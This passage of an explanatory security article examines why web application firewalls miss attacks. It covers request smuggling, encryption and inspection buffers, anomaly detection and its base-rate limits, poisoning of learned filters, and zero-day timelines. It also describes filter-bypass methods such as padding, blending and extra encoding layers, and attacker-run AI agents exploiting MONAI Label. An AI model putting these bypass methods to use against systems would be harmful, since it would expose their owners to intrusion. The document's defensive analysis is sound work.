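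The filter and the server can also differ on where a request ends. In request smuggling, the filter treats some text as the end of a harmless request, while the server treats it as the start of a new one, so the filter never applies its rules to the second request. Imperva's *Smuggling Requests with Chunked Extensions* describes a variant in which the two handle a malformed length marker differently. According to *WAF/IPS/IDS Detection Gap Analysis and Remediation Direction* (2026), PortSwigger, a web security company, reported in 2025 that ambiguity about request boundaries remained widespread in HTTP/1.1, an older but still common version of the web's protocol.

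### What the filter never reads

Sometimes the filter can't read the content of the traffic at all, most often because it is encrypted. If the library's staff visit an encrypted website, a filter at the edge of the network can see which address they connect to and roughly how much data they exchange, but not the pages themselves. Similarly, if software on the catalogue server opens an encrypted connection to the outside, an egress filter can block the destination but can't inspect what the server sends there.

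Decrypting traffic before filtering it doesn't always help. An attacker who controls software at both ends can encrypt a message before sending it, so a device that removes the outer encryption finds text it still can't read. Handley and colleagues accepted that neither a filter nor a normaliser can do much about encrypted or hidden channels between two compromised machines.

Filters also often inspect only the first part of a long request, because they have to hold what they inspect in memory before passing it on. A thousand simultaneous uploads of 10 megabytes each would need about 10 gigabytes. If the library's filter stops reading after 100 kilobytes and the catalogue accepts 10 megabytes, an attacker can put the exploit after 100 kilobytes of harmless filler. The library could reject every request over 100 kilobytes, but then readers couldn't upload scanned documents. Akhavani and colleagues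 mention an earlier bypass of Google Cloud Armor that used oversized requests, and Cloudflare enlarged its inspection buffer during the React2Shell emergency.

Attackers can also use methods that a better parser would not stop, because their traffic either bypasses the filter or looks legitimate. If the catalogue server still accepts connections from anywhere on the internet, someone who learns its address can connect to it directly and bypass a WAF that runs elsewhere. An attacker with a librarian's stolen password logs in just as the librarian would. If attackers have broken into the catalogue company and added their own code to its next update, the library's server downloads that code from the correct address, over a connection the library has expressly allowed.

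### The cost of decrypting traffic

Decrypting traffic to the library's own website is fairly simple, because the library owns the site and can give the WAF the keys. Inspecting the staff's connections to other websites is harder, since web encryption exists partly to stop a third party from doing this.

An inspection device answers the browser in the website's place, reads the decrypted traffic and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. The browser would normally refuse the connection because the device lacks the site's certificate, a signed document that proves the site's identity. Administrators get round this by installing their own certificate on every computer, which makes browsers trust any certificate the device issues. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, points out that the browser can then verify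 only its connection to the device and has to rely on the device to check the real website.

*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) found that many devices intercepted HTTPS traffic badly. Browsers and inspection products offer different encryption options when they open a connection, so a server can often detect interception when a request is labelled as coming from Firefox but the options don't match Firefox's. The researchers applied this test to nearly eight billion connections and graded the encryption of the intercepted ones.

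| Where they measured | Share intercepted | Intercepted connections made less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, US connections | 10.9% | 54% |

Interception modestly improved security for some older browsers. The researchers also tested products directly in early 2016. With default settings, 11 of 12 corporate inspection devices exposed connections to known attacks, and five introduced severe flaws, such as failing to check websites' certificates properly. Of 20 security programs for personal computers, 18 made connections less secure. An inspection device could therefore make it easier for someone else on the network path to impersonate a bank.

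Those products are a decade old, and later versions may well handle encryption better. Decrypting traffic also carries risks of its own. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) lists them for Stork, a research prototype that decrypts a user's traffic on the user's own computer. Anyone who steals Stork's signing key can impersonate any website to that user. Stork also holds every request and response in memory unencrypted, so an intruder who takes it over can read them all. In a central device serving a whole library, both risks would extend to every computer that trusts the device.

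Even then, some traffic escapes inspection because certain apps accept only particular keys for their own servers and refuse the substitute certificate. Stork has to exclude these apps. An organisation with a central device must either let their traffic through uninspected or block it.

### How far strict normalisation closes the gap

Akhavani and colleagues also built HTTP-Normalizer, a program that processes web requests before they reach the WAF. It parses each multipart request according to the grammar in the published internet standards, and rejects any request that breaks the grammar or depends on outdated features. Otherwise, it writes a new request in one standard form, using the parts it has parsed, and forwards that instead of the original. Its internal format cannot represent a malformed request, so its output is always well formed.

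The researchers tested the tool on 63 bypasses drawn from all twelve multipart classes. It rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's filter then blocked. The tool doesn't handle JSON or XML, which account for 856 of the paper's 1,207 bypasses, although according to the abstract it stops all of them. The method should extend to both formats, since they have published grammars, but someone would have to write and maintain a strict parser for each.

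It is less clear how much legitimate traffic HTTP-Normalizer would block. It accepted a set of requests from the test suites of three software projects, but programmers had written those requests to be valid. Real traffic includes old phone apps and home-made scripts that have always sent slightly irregular requests to servers that accept them. Akhavani and colleagues acknowledge that compatibility may stop vendors from enforcing the standards fully. If the library's loan machines sent irregular requests, the library would have to fix the machines or exempt them, and an exemption would let anyone who could imitate a loan machine exploit the discrepancy again.

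Even when the filter and the application agree on a request's structure, they may interpret its contents differently. If a well-formed request gives the page number twice, one program may use the first value and the other the last. A normaliser could block repeated fields, but some forms need them, such as a search form that lets a reader tick several subjects. Somebody has to study the particular application to decide which repeats to allow.

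Strict normalisation is still useful against attacks that the rules already describe. It removes an easy way of hiding them, and the evidence from multipart requests suggests that it can do so thoroughly. It does not help against a flaw that nobody has found, because an exploit such as the request for page zero can be well formed, and even the strictest normaliser would forward it with its meaning intact.

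## Allowing only traffic that looks normal or fits a specification

A filter can also describe legitimate traffic and block everything else. Writing that description doesn't require knowing which inputs trigger a particular flaw, so it can be done before anyone has found the flaw. The filter stops every exploit that falls outside the description, including zero-days, but misses any that fit it. Legitimate requests that fall outside the description are false positives, so narrowing it tends to block more attacks but also more legitimate requests.

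A program can estimate G from recorded traffic, which is called anomaly detection, or a person can write a specification of what the application should accept.

### The variety of attack code

One argument for describing legitimate traffic is that attack code varies too much to describe. An attacker who overruns a buffer often sends code for the program to run, and can encrypt that code with a new key each time so that no two copies look alike. Each copy still needs a short unencrypted routine, the decoder, that decrypts the rest. If all decoders had something in common, a signature could match it.

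In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (2007), Song, Locasto and colleagues searched for such a common feature. Their program generated ten-byte sequences, ran each one in an emulator, and kept those that rewrote nearby memory as a decoder does. After several weeks it had found about two million different sequences and was still finding more. Their bytes were spread so evenly that they contained little pattern for a statistical model to use. The researchers concluded that modelling normal content was more promising than modelling attacks.

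The evidence is a little weaker than the paper's title suggests. Two million is a tiny fraction of the 2<sup>80</sup> possible ten-byte sequences, and real decoders are usually 30 to 50 bytes long. The paper's estimate that covering 30-byte decoders could take about 2<sup>240</sup> signatures simply counts every possible 30-byte string. Still, an attacker clearly has many variants to choose from. Song and colleagues also warned that some decoders would probably fall within what a site counts as normal traffic.

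### Learning what is normal

Suppose the library's filter records a month of catalogue searches. Nearly all the search texts are under 80 characters and consist mostly of letters and spaces, and the page numbers run from 1 to 40. The filter then scores each new request by how far it departs from these patterns, and blocks those that score above a threshold.

Whether this stops the page-zero exploit depends on what the filter measures. A filter that learns which characters appear in the page field would let a 0 through, because page numbers such as 10 and 20 contain one. A filter that learns the range of page numbers would block it, even if nobody at the library knew about the flaw. But it would also block a legitimate request for page 41, which is outside the range it learned.

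### The base-rate problem

False positives are a major obstacle because attacks are so rare that even a filter with a low false positive rate can flag far more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose a large site receives a billion requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter flags 99% of the attacks and 0.1% of the legitimate requests. On an average day it flags 99 attacks and about a million legitimate requests, so a flagged request has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of being an attack.

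Bayes' rule gives the general result. Let *b* be the base rate (the share of requests that are attacks), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Then:

P(attack | flagged) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The two terms in the denominator are the flagged attacks and the flagged legitimate requests, each as a share of all traffic. For half the flagged requests to be attacks, the terms must be equal. So with *b* = 10<sup>−7</sup> and *d* = 0.99, *f* must be about 9.9 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or about one in ten million, which is 10,000 times lower than 0.1%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this.

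Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small office network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be correct if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct even if it caught every intrusion. Axelsson thought staff would start ignoring alarms well before the false-positive rate got that high. He cited research on operators in power stations and paper mills because nobody had run such experiments on security staff. The few published results for anomaly detectors showed false-positive rates at least ten times too high, while the best signature-based detectors came close to the target.

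The result depends on the assumed number of attacks. A billion real requests would probably include far more than 100 crude attacks, but signatures already catch many of those. An anomaly detector is mainly useful for catching the few attacks that signatures miss, and a very low base rate is realistic for those.

When a filter blocks requests automatically instead of alerting staff, nobody has to investigate each alarm. The site might accept such a filter even if most of its alarms were false, as long as it turned away few people. But with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per request, about 5% of page loads will include a wrongly blocked request if each page takes 50 requests and the errors are independent.

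A second check can make false positives much less disruptive. Song and colleagues describe a shadow honeypot, in which the filter sends suspicious requests to a heavily monitored copy of the application instead of blocking them. The copy shares the original's data and answers legitimate requests normally, so a false positive causes only a delay. In the example above, the slow copy would handle about a million requests a day instead of a billion. But it can confirm only attacks that its monitoring detects, such as forbidden writes to memory, and it never receives attacks that the first filter classified as normal.

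### Attacks that imitate normal traffic

An attacker who knows what a filter measures can try to make an attack look normal. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues tested this in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006) against PAYL, a research detector that records how often each byte value appears in normal packets of a given length. They re-encoded an attack and added filler until its byte frequencies resembled those of ordinary web traffic.

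The researchers assumed that the attacker knew which detector the target used, but not its exact threshold, and could watch normal traffic to the target, for example from a compromised machine at a partner organisation. The researchers trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their university department, over four million packets, and gave the attacker traffic from a fifteenth day. Between 8 and 40 packets were enough for the attacker to build a usable imitation of PAYL's model.

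PAYL's threshold could be set to catch every attack from an earlier disguise tool, but the blended attacks scored far below it. Lowering the threshold until PAYL flagged 10% of normal packets didn't stop them either, because the attacker could spread the attack over more packets, such as five packets of 730 bytes. A version of PAYL that counted pairs of bytes did only slightly better, because normal traffic varied more on that measure and the threshold had to be higher.

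PAYL is a simple detector by today's standards, and Fogla and colleagues noted that methods which analyse the structure or meaning of a message might detect a blended attack. They also suggested choosing at random which pairs of bytes to count and keeping the choice secret. Preliminary tests were promising, but combining several such models takes more computing power. The choice would also have to stay secret from an attacker who could buy the product and experiment with it.

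### Learning from traffic that attackers can send

A filter that learns from live traffic also learns from any attacks in it. *WAPP* (2026) presents a system that writes rules for each web form field based on observed values, and tests it with some malicious values among them. The malicious requests in the test had passed the existing signature filter and succeeded, as a zero-day exploit might.

One test used the username field of a practice application. After learning from clean traffic, the system blocked all ten test attacks. When 0.5% of the training traffic was malicious (about five requests among 990 harmless ones), it let half of the attacks through, and at 1% it let all of them through.

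The researchers then made the system ignore sources that had repeatedly triggered alarms and require evidence from at least 50 addresses over at least 12 hours. The system also allowed a special character in a field only if at least 90% of the observed values contained it, so it would reject a username with a dot unless nearly all the others had one. With these safeguards, it blocked every test attack even when 10% of the training traffic was malicious, but it also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate entry in a comment field.

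In a separate test, a simulated attacker adapted to the safeguards by sending requests from 60 addresses over more than 12 hours. The attack still failed, because the character the attacker wanted the system to accept appeared in at most half of the values. The 90% requirement stopped this attack, but it also caused most of the false positives.

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that some errors are unavoidable when a program learns signatures from samples an attacker can shape. Suppose an exploit must contain four particular byte strings, and the correct signature blocks any message that contains all four. The attacker adds decoys so that the learner has 16 equally plausible candidates for each necessary string, which makes 16<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 possible signatures. In the worst case, each mistake eliminates only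 half of them, so the attacker can force at least log<sub>2</sub> 65,536 = 16 mistakes.

The number rises sharply if the learner has to avoid one kind of mistake altogether. With *n* necessary strings and *r* candidates for each, the minimum numbers of mistakes an attacker can force are:

| What the learner must avoid | Mistakes an attacker can force | With *n* = 4, *r* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of error | *n* log<sub>2</sub> *r* | 16 of either kind |
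| All false positives | *n*(*r* − 1) | 60 missed attacks |
| All missed attacks | *r*<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 | 65,535 false positives |

A busy website is closest to the second row because it can tolerate very few false positives. In that case, the attacker could get 60 attacks through before the learner found the right rule, and the learner can start only after somebody has identified a first attack.

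Venkataraman and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how the learner works. They also assumed, in the learner's favour, that it receives the right answer after every guess and that the necessary strings never change. Under those conditions, the learner can eventually find the correct signature. The minimum number of mistakes is also lower when the exploit looks unlike normal traffic. If no more than two of the four strings ever appear together in legitimate messages, the minimum for a common class of learner falls from 16 to four. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) reported that the first systems of this kind were highly successful against attackers who did not try to adapt.

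### From laboratory tests to live traffic

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used learned detectors when these did so well in published tests. They noted that machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble its training examples, while a detector of new attacks has to recognise something unlike them. Ordinary network traffic also varies so much that most unusual traffic is harmless. If an alarm shows only that a request is unusual, an analyst has to spend time working out whether it is an attack. False alarms are therefore a bigger problem for a detector than bad suggestions are for a film recommendation service, which can make many of them without doing much harm.

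They also thought the tests were poor, partly because organisations rarely release recordings of their real traffic, so researchers relied on old or simulated data. Axelsson had raised a related concern about a large US military evaluation, in which the attacks changed between training and testing but the background traffic apparently did not. A detector with far too narrow a definition of normal traffic could do well in such a test and then raise constant alarms on a real network.

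High accuracy figures are still common. *Adaptive Dual-Layer Web Application Firewall (ADL-WAF) Leveraging Machine Learning* (2025) reports an overall accuracy of 99.88% for a filter that combines two learned models. Accuracy is the share of all requests that a filter classifies correctly, so it depends heavily on how many of those requests are attacks. On the site with a billion daily requests and 100 attacks, a filter that blocked nothing would be 99.99999% accurate. According to the paper, the filter may also struggle with attacks that mimic normal requests, such as repeated attempts to guess a password.

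Language models can often explain what an attack is trying to do, but they can still fail to flag it. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on web requests. The models were generally good at naming the type of attack and explaining its purpose, but less reliable at judging how serious it was. When deciding whether a request was an attack, they missed some attacks. The researchers attributed at most half of these misses to a failure to understand the request. In the other cases, they found that the model understood the attack well enough but still made the wrong decision.

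The detection test included only 75 harmless requests, far too few to measure the low false-positive rates that a busy site needs. A tester would need about 30 million harmless requests with no false positives to show with 95% confidence that a filter's false-positive rate is below one in ten million.

*WAPP* tested its rules in a working filter with live requests, but it used controlled applications instead of production traffic. It compared rules from a statistical program with rules written by a language model. The model's rules blocked none of 50 legitimate usernames, while the statistical rules blocked 38. Both sets stopped all ten attacks on the username field. The model wrote its rules in advance and did not have to judge each request, which saves a lot of computation on a busy site.

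### Writing down what the application accepts

A written specification doesn't depend on past traffic, so an attacker can't corrupt it by sending unusual requests. For the library's catalogue, it might require a search request to have exactly two fields: a text of up to 200 characters and a page number that is a whole number from 1 to 500. Programmers often write such specifications in a standard format called a schema, which a filter can enforce.

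This specification blocks the page-zero exploit, and its writer needs to know only that the catalogue's own pages never request page zero. A writer who carelessly allowed "any whole number that is not negative" would let the exploit through, so blocking it depends partly on luck. But a tight specification leaves fewer inputs that any unknown exploit could use.

In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) developed this idea into a research programme called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. LangSec treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, which is a precisely defined set of strings. The program should check each input with a recogniser, a program that decides whether a string belongs to the language, and reject anything invalid before the rest of its code uses the input.

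Much existing software instead scatters its input checks throughout the program, and these checks don't match what its programmers assumed about the data, according to *Language-theoretic Security*, the LANGSEC programme's website. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* suggests thinking of an exploit as an unexpected computation triggered by an input, usually because the code that should have rejected that input has a bug.

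A recogniser must be powerful enough for the language it checks. A regular expression can check that a page number contains only digits, but checking that brackets nested to any depth all close takes a more powerful recogniser. If an input can contain a whole program, and its validity depends on what that program does, no recogniser can decide every case, for the same reason that no filter can detect every attack on every program. LangSec therefore recommends designing input formats that are simple enough to check.

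The specification also has to be complete. *Stopping 0 Days with Formal Languages* (2017), a LangSec presentation, warns that gaps in a specification lead different programmers to write parsers that disagree. The library could avoid some of these disagreements by using the same recogniser in the filter and the catalogue, but a bug in that recogniser would then affect both.

Specifications work best against exploits that need malformed input. Suppose a loan machine's message declares that it contains 60 bytes of text but actually contains 10. A program that sends back 60 bytes without checking will include 50 bytes from neighbouring memory, which might hold a password. A recogniser that compares the declared length with the actual length rejects the message, whether or not anyone knows how the program would have handled it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library made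 public in 2014, worked in much this way. The standard for those messages already required recipients to discard any whose declared length was too large, so a recogniser that enforced it would have stopped the exploit.

Specifications take work to write and to keep current. If the library adds a field for the year of publication and nobody updates the filter, it will block every search that uses the new field. Rules also protect only the requests they apply to. In one of *WAPP*'s tests, 12 of 100 attacks got through because they changed the request's path so that it no longer matched the one the rule covered.

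### Valid requests that do harm

A filter that enforces a specification can't block an exploit that is valid input. For example, a 200-byte message from a loan machine fits the message format but still overruns the 64-byte buffer.

Free text is harder still to filter, because a comment field has to accept almost anything a reader might type. *WAPP* found that legitimate and malicious comments used the same punctuation. Its statistical rules blocked all ten attacks on a comment field but also 39 of 50 legitimate comments. The language model's rules blocked 13 of the legitimate comments and let two of the ten attacks through. By contrast, there were no false positives on fields that accept only whole numbers, and the learned rules on tightly constrained fields blocked attacks that had got past the OWASP Core Rule Set.

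For the loan-history flaw, no choice of G works, because every account number is valid for its owner. The filter would have to check whether the requester owns the account, and someone would have to think of adding that check without knowing that the application lacked it.

Anomaly detection can help if the attacker requests many accounts. No ordinary reader requests 4,000 different accounts in an hour, so a filter that counts requests per login could stop the theft early. But an attacker who wants one person's loan history needs only one request, and it looks the same as the request that person would send.

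## The race between the first exploit and the first rule

When generic rules and descriptions of normal traffic both miss a new exploit, attackers can keep using it until somebody writes a rule for that flaw. A vulnerable system is exposed from the first exploit anywhere until the day its owner installs the patch, and this exposure has three periods.

| Period | Begins with | Ends with | What a filter can rely on |
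|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden period | First exploitation (*t*<sub>e</sub>) | Disclosure (*t*<sub>0</sub>) | Generic rules and descriptions of normal traffic |
| Rule-writing period | Disclosure (*t*<sub>0</sub>) | A working rule (*t*<sub>s</sub>) | The same, though owners can now switch off the affected feature |
| Patching period | A working rule (*t*<sub>s</sub>) | Installed patch (*t*<sub>a</sub>) | A rule written for the flaw |

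A rule written for a flaw helps only in the patching period. Suppose attackers first use the catalogue's page-zero flaw on 1 March. The catalogue's maker announces the flaw on 10 May, a working rule arrives on 12 May, and the library installs the patch on 11 June. The hidden period lasts 70 days, the rule-writing period two and the patching period 30, so the rule can help on 30 of the 102 days. Writing the rule twice as fast would add only one day to those 30.

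Speed matters more if we count attacks instead of days, because attacks usually multiply after disclosure. If libraries faced one attack a day before the announcement and 1,000 a day afterwards, there would be 70 attacks in the hidden period, 2,000 in the rule-writing period and 30,000 in the patching period. A perfect rule would then stop about 94% of the attacks, and writing it a day sooner would stop another 1,000. Such a rule would greatly help an ordinary library, but not one that a spy agency had singled out in March.

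### How long attackers keep a flaw to themselves

In 2012, Bilge and Dumitras estimated the length of the hidden period using records of files that had appeared on 11 million computers. They looked for malicious files that exploited known flaws, and checked which had appeared before the flaw's disclosure. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average, which shows that a hidden period can last most of a year. Eighteen is a small sample, and the method covers only exploits that arrive as files, so the average is a poor guide to attacks on web servers today.

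In Google's annual review, Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025 but did not give an average duration. Of the 90, 43 (48%) were in enterprise products, the highest number and share so far. Many of these products are servers or network devices that accept outside connections, so a filter may have a chance to inspect the attack. The other 47 were in products such as phones, personal computers and browsers.

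One of the enterprise cases was Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use for tasks such as accounting. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in it by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed, and Charrier and colleagues report suspicious activity from as early as 10 July. The attackers worked in secret for at least seven weeks, until late September, when they sought payment by emailing executives at many companies to say they had stolen the companies' data.

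Investigators often can't establish when exploitation began. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, describes intrusions in which a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed in place for 393 days on average. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they notice such an intrusion, the record of how it began is gone. Published dates of first exploitation are therefore likely to be too late, which makes the period of undetected exploitation look shorter than it was.

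### What the time-to-exploit figures measure

Mandiant also publishes a widely quoted average called the mean time to exploit. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at −7 days for 2025. The measure runs from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation, so a negative value means that exploitation came first on average. Individual flaws can vary widely around that average. For example, the mean would be −7 if attackers exploited three flaws 25, 15 and 10 days before the patch and two others 5 and 10 days after it.

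The average fell from 63 days for 2018 and 2019 to 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, then to 32 days for 2021 and 2022, according to Duo, a security company. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports an average of five days for 2023, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024.

This average can fall because attackers exploit patched flaws sooner or because zero-days make up more of the sample. The share of zero-days barely changed while the average fell from 44 days to 32, so attackers had probably become faster. In 2023 the share rose from about 62% to 70%, which probably explains part of the drop to five days. CPO Magazine notes that first exploitation dates are often missing, or known only to the month or quarter.

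Defenders have a little more time when a patch comes out before the first attack. Of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, attackers first used 41 after the patch came out. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that the first attack on these flaws was most likely to come within a month of the patch and nearly always came within six months. An owner who takes two weeks to install updates would have patched some of these flaws in time but not others.

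Other widely quoted figures measure the time between different events. The security company Rapid7 (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its addition to a list of exploited vulnerabilities that the US agency CISA keeps. The median fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. The mean is much higher because some flaws reach the list long after publication.

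| Measure | Starts | Stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitras, mean | First known exploitation | Disclosure | 312 days |
| Mandiant, mean for 2025 | Patch release | First known exploitation | −7 days |
| Rapid7, median for 2025 | Publication | CISA's listing | 5.0 days |
| Rapid7, mean for 2025 | Publication | CISA's listing | 28.5 days |

These results don't contradict each other, but only the first measures the hidden period, and none measures how long it takes to write a working rule.

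Rapid7's measure also depends on how quickly CISA lists a flaw, and CISA doesn't list every exploited flaw. VulnCheck, another security firm, set up vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records system, as decoys in seven countries. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers began exploiting five flaws within 24 hours after they were added to CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, on 8 November 2026. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws. By early December, CISA had listed none of them, so a clinic that used CISA's list to decide what to patch first would have had no warning from it.

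### More flaws, and faster exploits

AI has greatly increased the number of software flaws people find. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, on 7 April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws. According to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic says the project has identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

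Few of these have become public. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck could credit Anthropic with only 442 catalogue entries by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Some findings may be duplicates, and some fixes may have appeared without a catalogue entry or without naming Anthropic. But many of the flaws probably have no fix yet. The software's maker may know about them, but most rule writers don't. If an attacker independently finds one while the maker is still working on the patch, a hidden period begins.

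Mythos Preview can't have started the general rise in disclosures. In *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, Poleg found that severe disclosures by twenty large companies were already rising steeply in February, two months before the announcement. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase, but that more people may also be looking for flaws.

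Google's threat intelligence team examined the wider trend in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the findings. The team counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. It attributed the increase in exploited vulnerabilities mainly to attackers quickly writing exploits for dangerous flaws, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". It also thought attackers might find it easier to have AI compare a patched program with the old version than to look for unknown flaws.

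If so, AI has so far put the most pressure on defenders after a flaw is disclosed, when a filter rule can help. But a rule that arrives two days after disclosure is less useful if attackers need only one day.

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for flaws, gives makers a fixed time to respond before it publishes the details. It will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Earlier publication shortens the hidden period for flaws that attackers already know about, but it may reveal other flaws to them before the maker has finished the patch.

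### An unknown flaw found during an attack

In September 2026, during a real attack, AI agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a free server program that research teams use to label medical scans. Amazon discovered the operation because the attacker had left the agents' control panel on the internet without a password. The panel showed the agents' instructions and their work. Amazon attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a China-linked group.

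The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source system for testing security. The human operator gave them a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning a command line on the target machine. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes a long series of failures. The agents spent about 16 hours trying to break in through a database server. They then collected about 80 real usernames from staff directories and research papers, and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of names and passwords.

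Finally, the agents tried MONAI Label. The program let users name the files they uploaded but didn't check that each file stayed inside the storage folder. The agents went from mapping the program's interface to writing files elsewhere on the server in about 11 minutes. They gained full control in a later session, as The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) explains, although some accounts of the attack imply they did so within those 11 minutes.

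Amazon was highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no fix, warning or earlier mention of it, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026). The agents could still have drawn on experience with similar flaws in other programs, since this type of mistake is well known.

The attack began on 8 September. The maintainers added a fix to the public source code on 19 October and published a warning in the week of Amazon's announcement in November. The flaw therefore stayed hidden for about ten weeks, or six if the public fix counts as disclosure. On 21 November, owners still had no corrected version to install. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that the flaw was on CISA's list by 24 November.

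Filters could have helped in this case, even before anyone knew about the flaw. A generic rule against file paths that lead out of their folder might have blocked the upload. A packet firewall that allowed connections only from the research team's computers would have kept outsiders from reaching MONAI Label directly. The Hacker News recommends blocking untrusted access and turning on the program's login, which is off by default. But such a firewall would not have protected a server that had to accept uploads from strangers.

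The agents' persistence may matter more than the 11 minutes. A human attacker might well have moved on to an easier target after a day of failures, but the agents kept going without anyone telling them what to try next. If running such agents becomes cheap, attackers can look for unknown flaws in obscure programs that few defenders have examined.

### Why the exploited share has stayed low

Most newly disclosed flaws never lead to a known attack. VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws published by 13 November 2026, about twice as many as in all of 2025. Attackers had exploited about 1.4% of them, a share that KIberblick reports has remained stable. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similar share, about 1%, for flaws found with AI. So far, AI seems to have helped people find flaws more than it has helped attackers exploit them.

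But if the total grows and the share stays the same, more flaws are exploited. At 1.4%, the number would rise from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 by mid-November 2026. Google's counts are much lower but also rose, from 127 in a year to 141 in eight months. The 2026 share may still rise, since attackers have had little time to exploit flaws published in October or November.

The percentage is also hard to compare between years. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploitation, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones because more organisations can now create catalogue entries. The extra entries increase the number of published flaws without software being less secure, so the exploited share could stay level even if attackers were becoming more successful.

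The flaws also differ in how dangerous they are. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found that exploitation is concentrated in a small group of high-impact flaws. AI may be adding to that group, since *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws found with AI let an attacker run code on the target remotely. Rule writers couldn't keep up with 10,000 new flaws a month, so it helps that only a small share are exploited, but they have to choose the right ones before the attacks begin.

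The share also counts each flaw only once, whether attackers use it against one university or a million websites. It covers only published flaws, so it leaves out those that attackers are still using in secret and can't be used to estimate how common undetected zero-day attacks are.

### React2Shell, a race that defenders started early

React2Shell, the critical React flaw of December 2025, is a strong case for filters because defenders had a head start. The flaw was in how some React servers turn incoming data back into the objects a program works with. An attacker could run code on the server by sending a single request, without logging in. Security researcher Lachlan Davidson found the flaw and reported it privately.

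Before the React2Shell flaw became public on 3 December, Vercel, which hosts websites and develops the React-based framework Next.js, contacted other large providers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* says that every major provider had protections in place by the time of the announcement, so their customers did not have to wait for a rule to be written.

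The preparation mattered because attackers moved quickly. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports exploitation attempts within hours of the announcement, so an unprotected website would have had very little time to install a patch. By the afternoon of 11 December, requests had matched Cloudflare's rules for the flaw 582 million times, with a peak of 12.7 million in one hour. Not all of these were attacks, since some of the most active senders identified themselves as security scanners.

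The first rules were not enough, so Cloudflare added more to catch modified versions of the exploit. Researchers soon found two more flaws in the same part of React, and one of the fixes was incomplete and needed correction.

### Twenty ways past a prepared filter

Vercel expected people to look for ways around its WAF, so it offered $50,000 for each new technique. The programme received 156 reports from 116 researchers. Vercel accepted 38 of the reports and paid $1 million for 20 distinct bypasses. This overlap suggests that researchers often found the same bypass independently, so attackers could probably have found some of these bypasses too.

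Each confirmed bypass led to a new test and a change to the rules. Vercel released 20 updates in the first 48 hours, and its average response time fell from two hours to 30 minutes. It also shared the techniques with other providers.

Davidson and a research partner found two bypasses. One exploited a difference in how the filter and React parsed text. The exploit could make React decode the same text repeatedly, so if the filter decoded it a fixed number of times, an attacker could add one more layer of encoding. Vercel changed the filter to keep decoding until nothing remained to decode. The other bypass avoided a short piece of text from the original exploit that the rules looked for. Vercel's engineers knew exactly which flaw they were protecting against, but they still had to guess the forms an attack might take.

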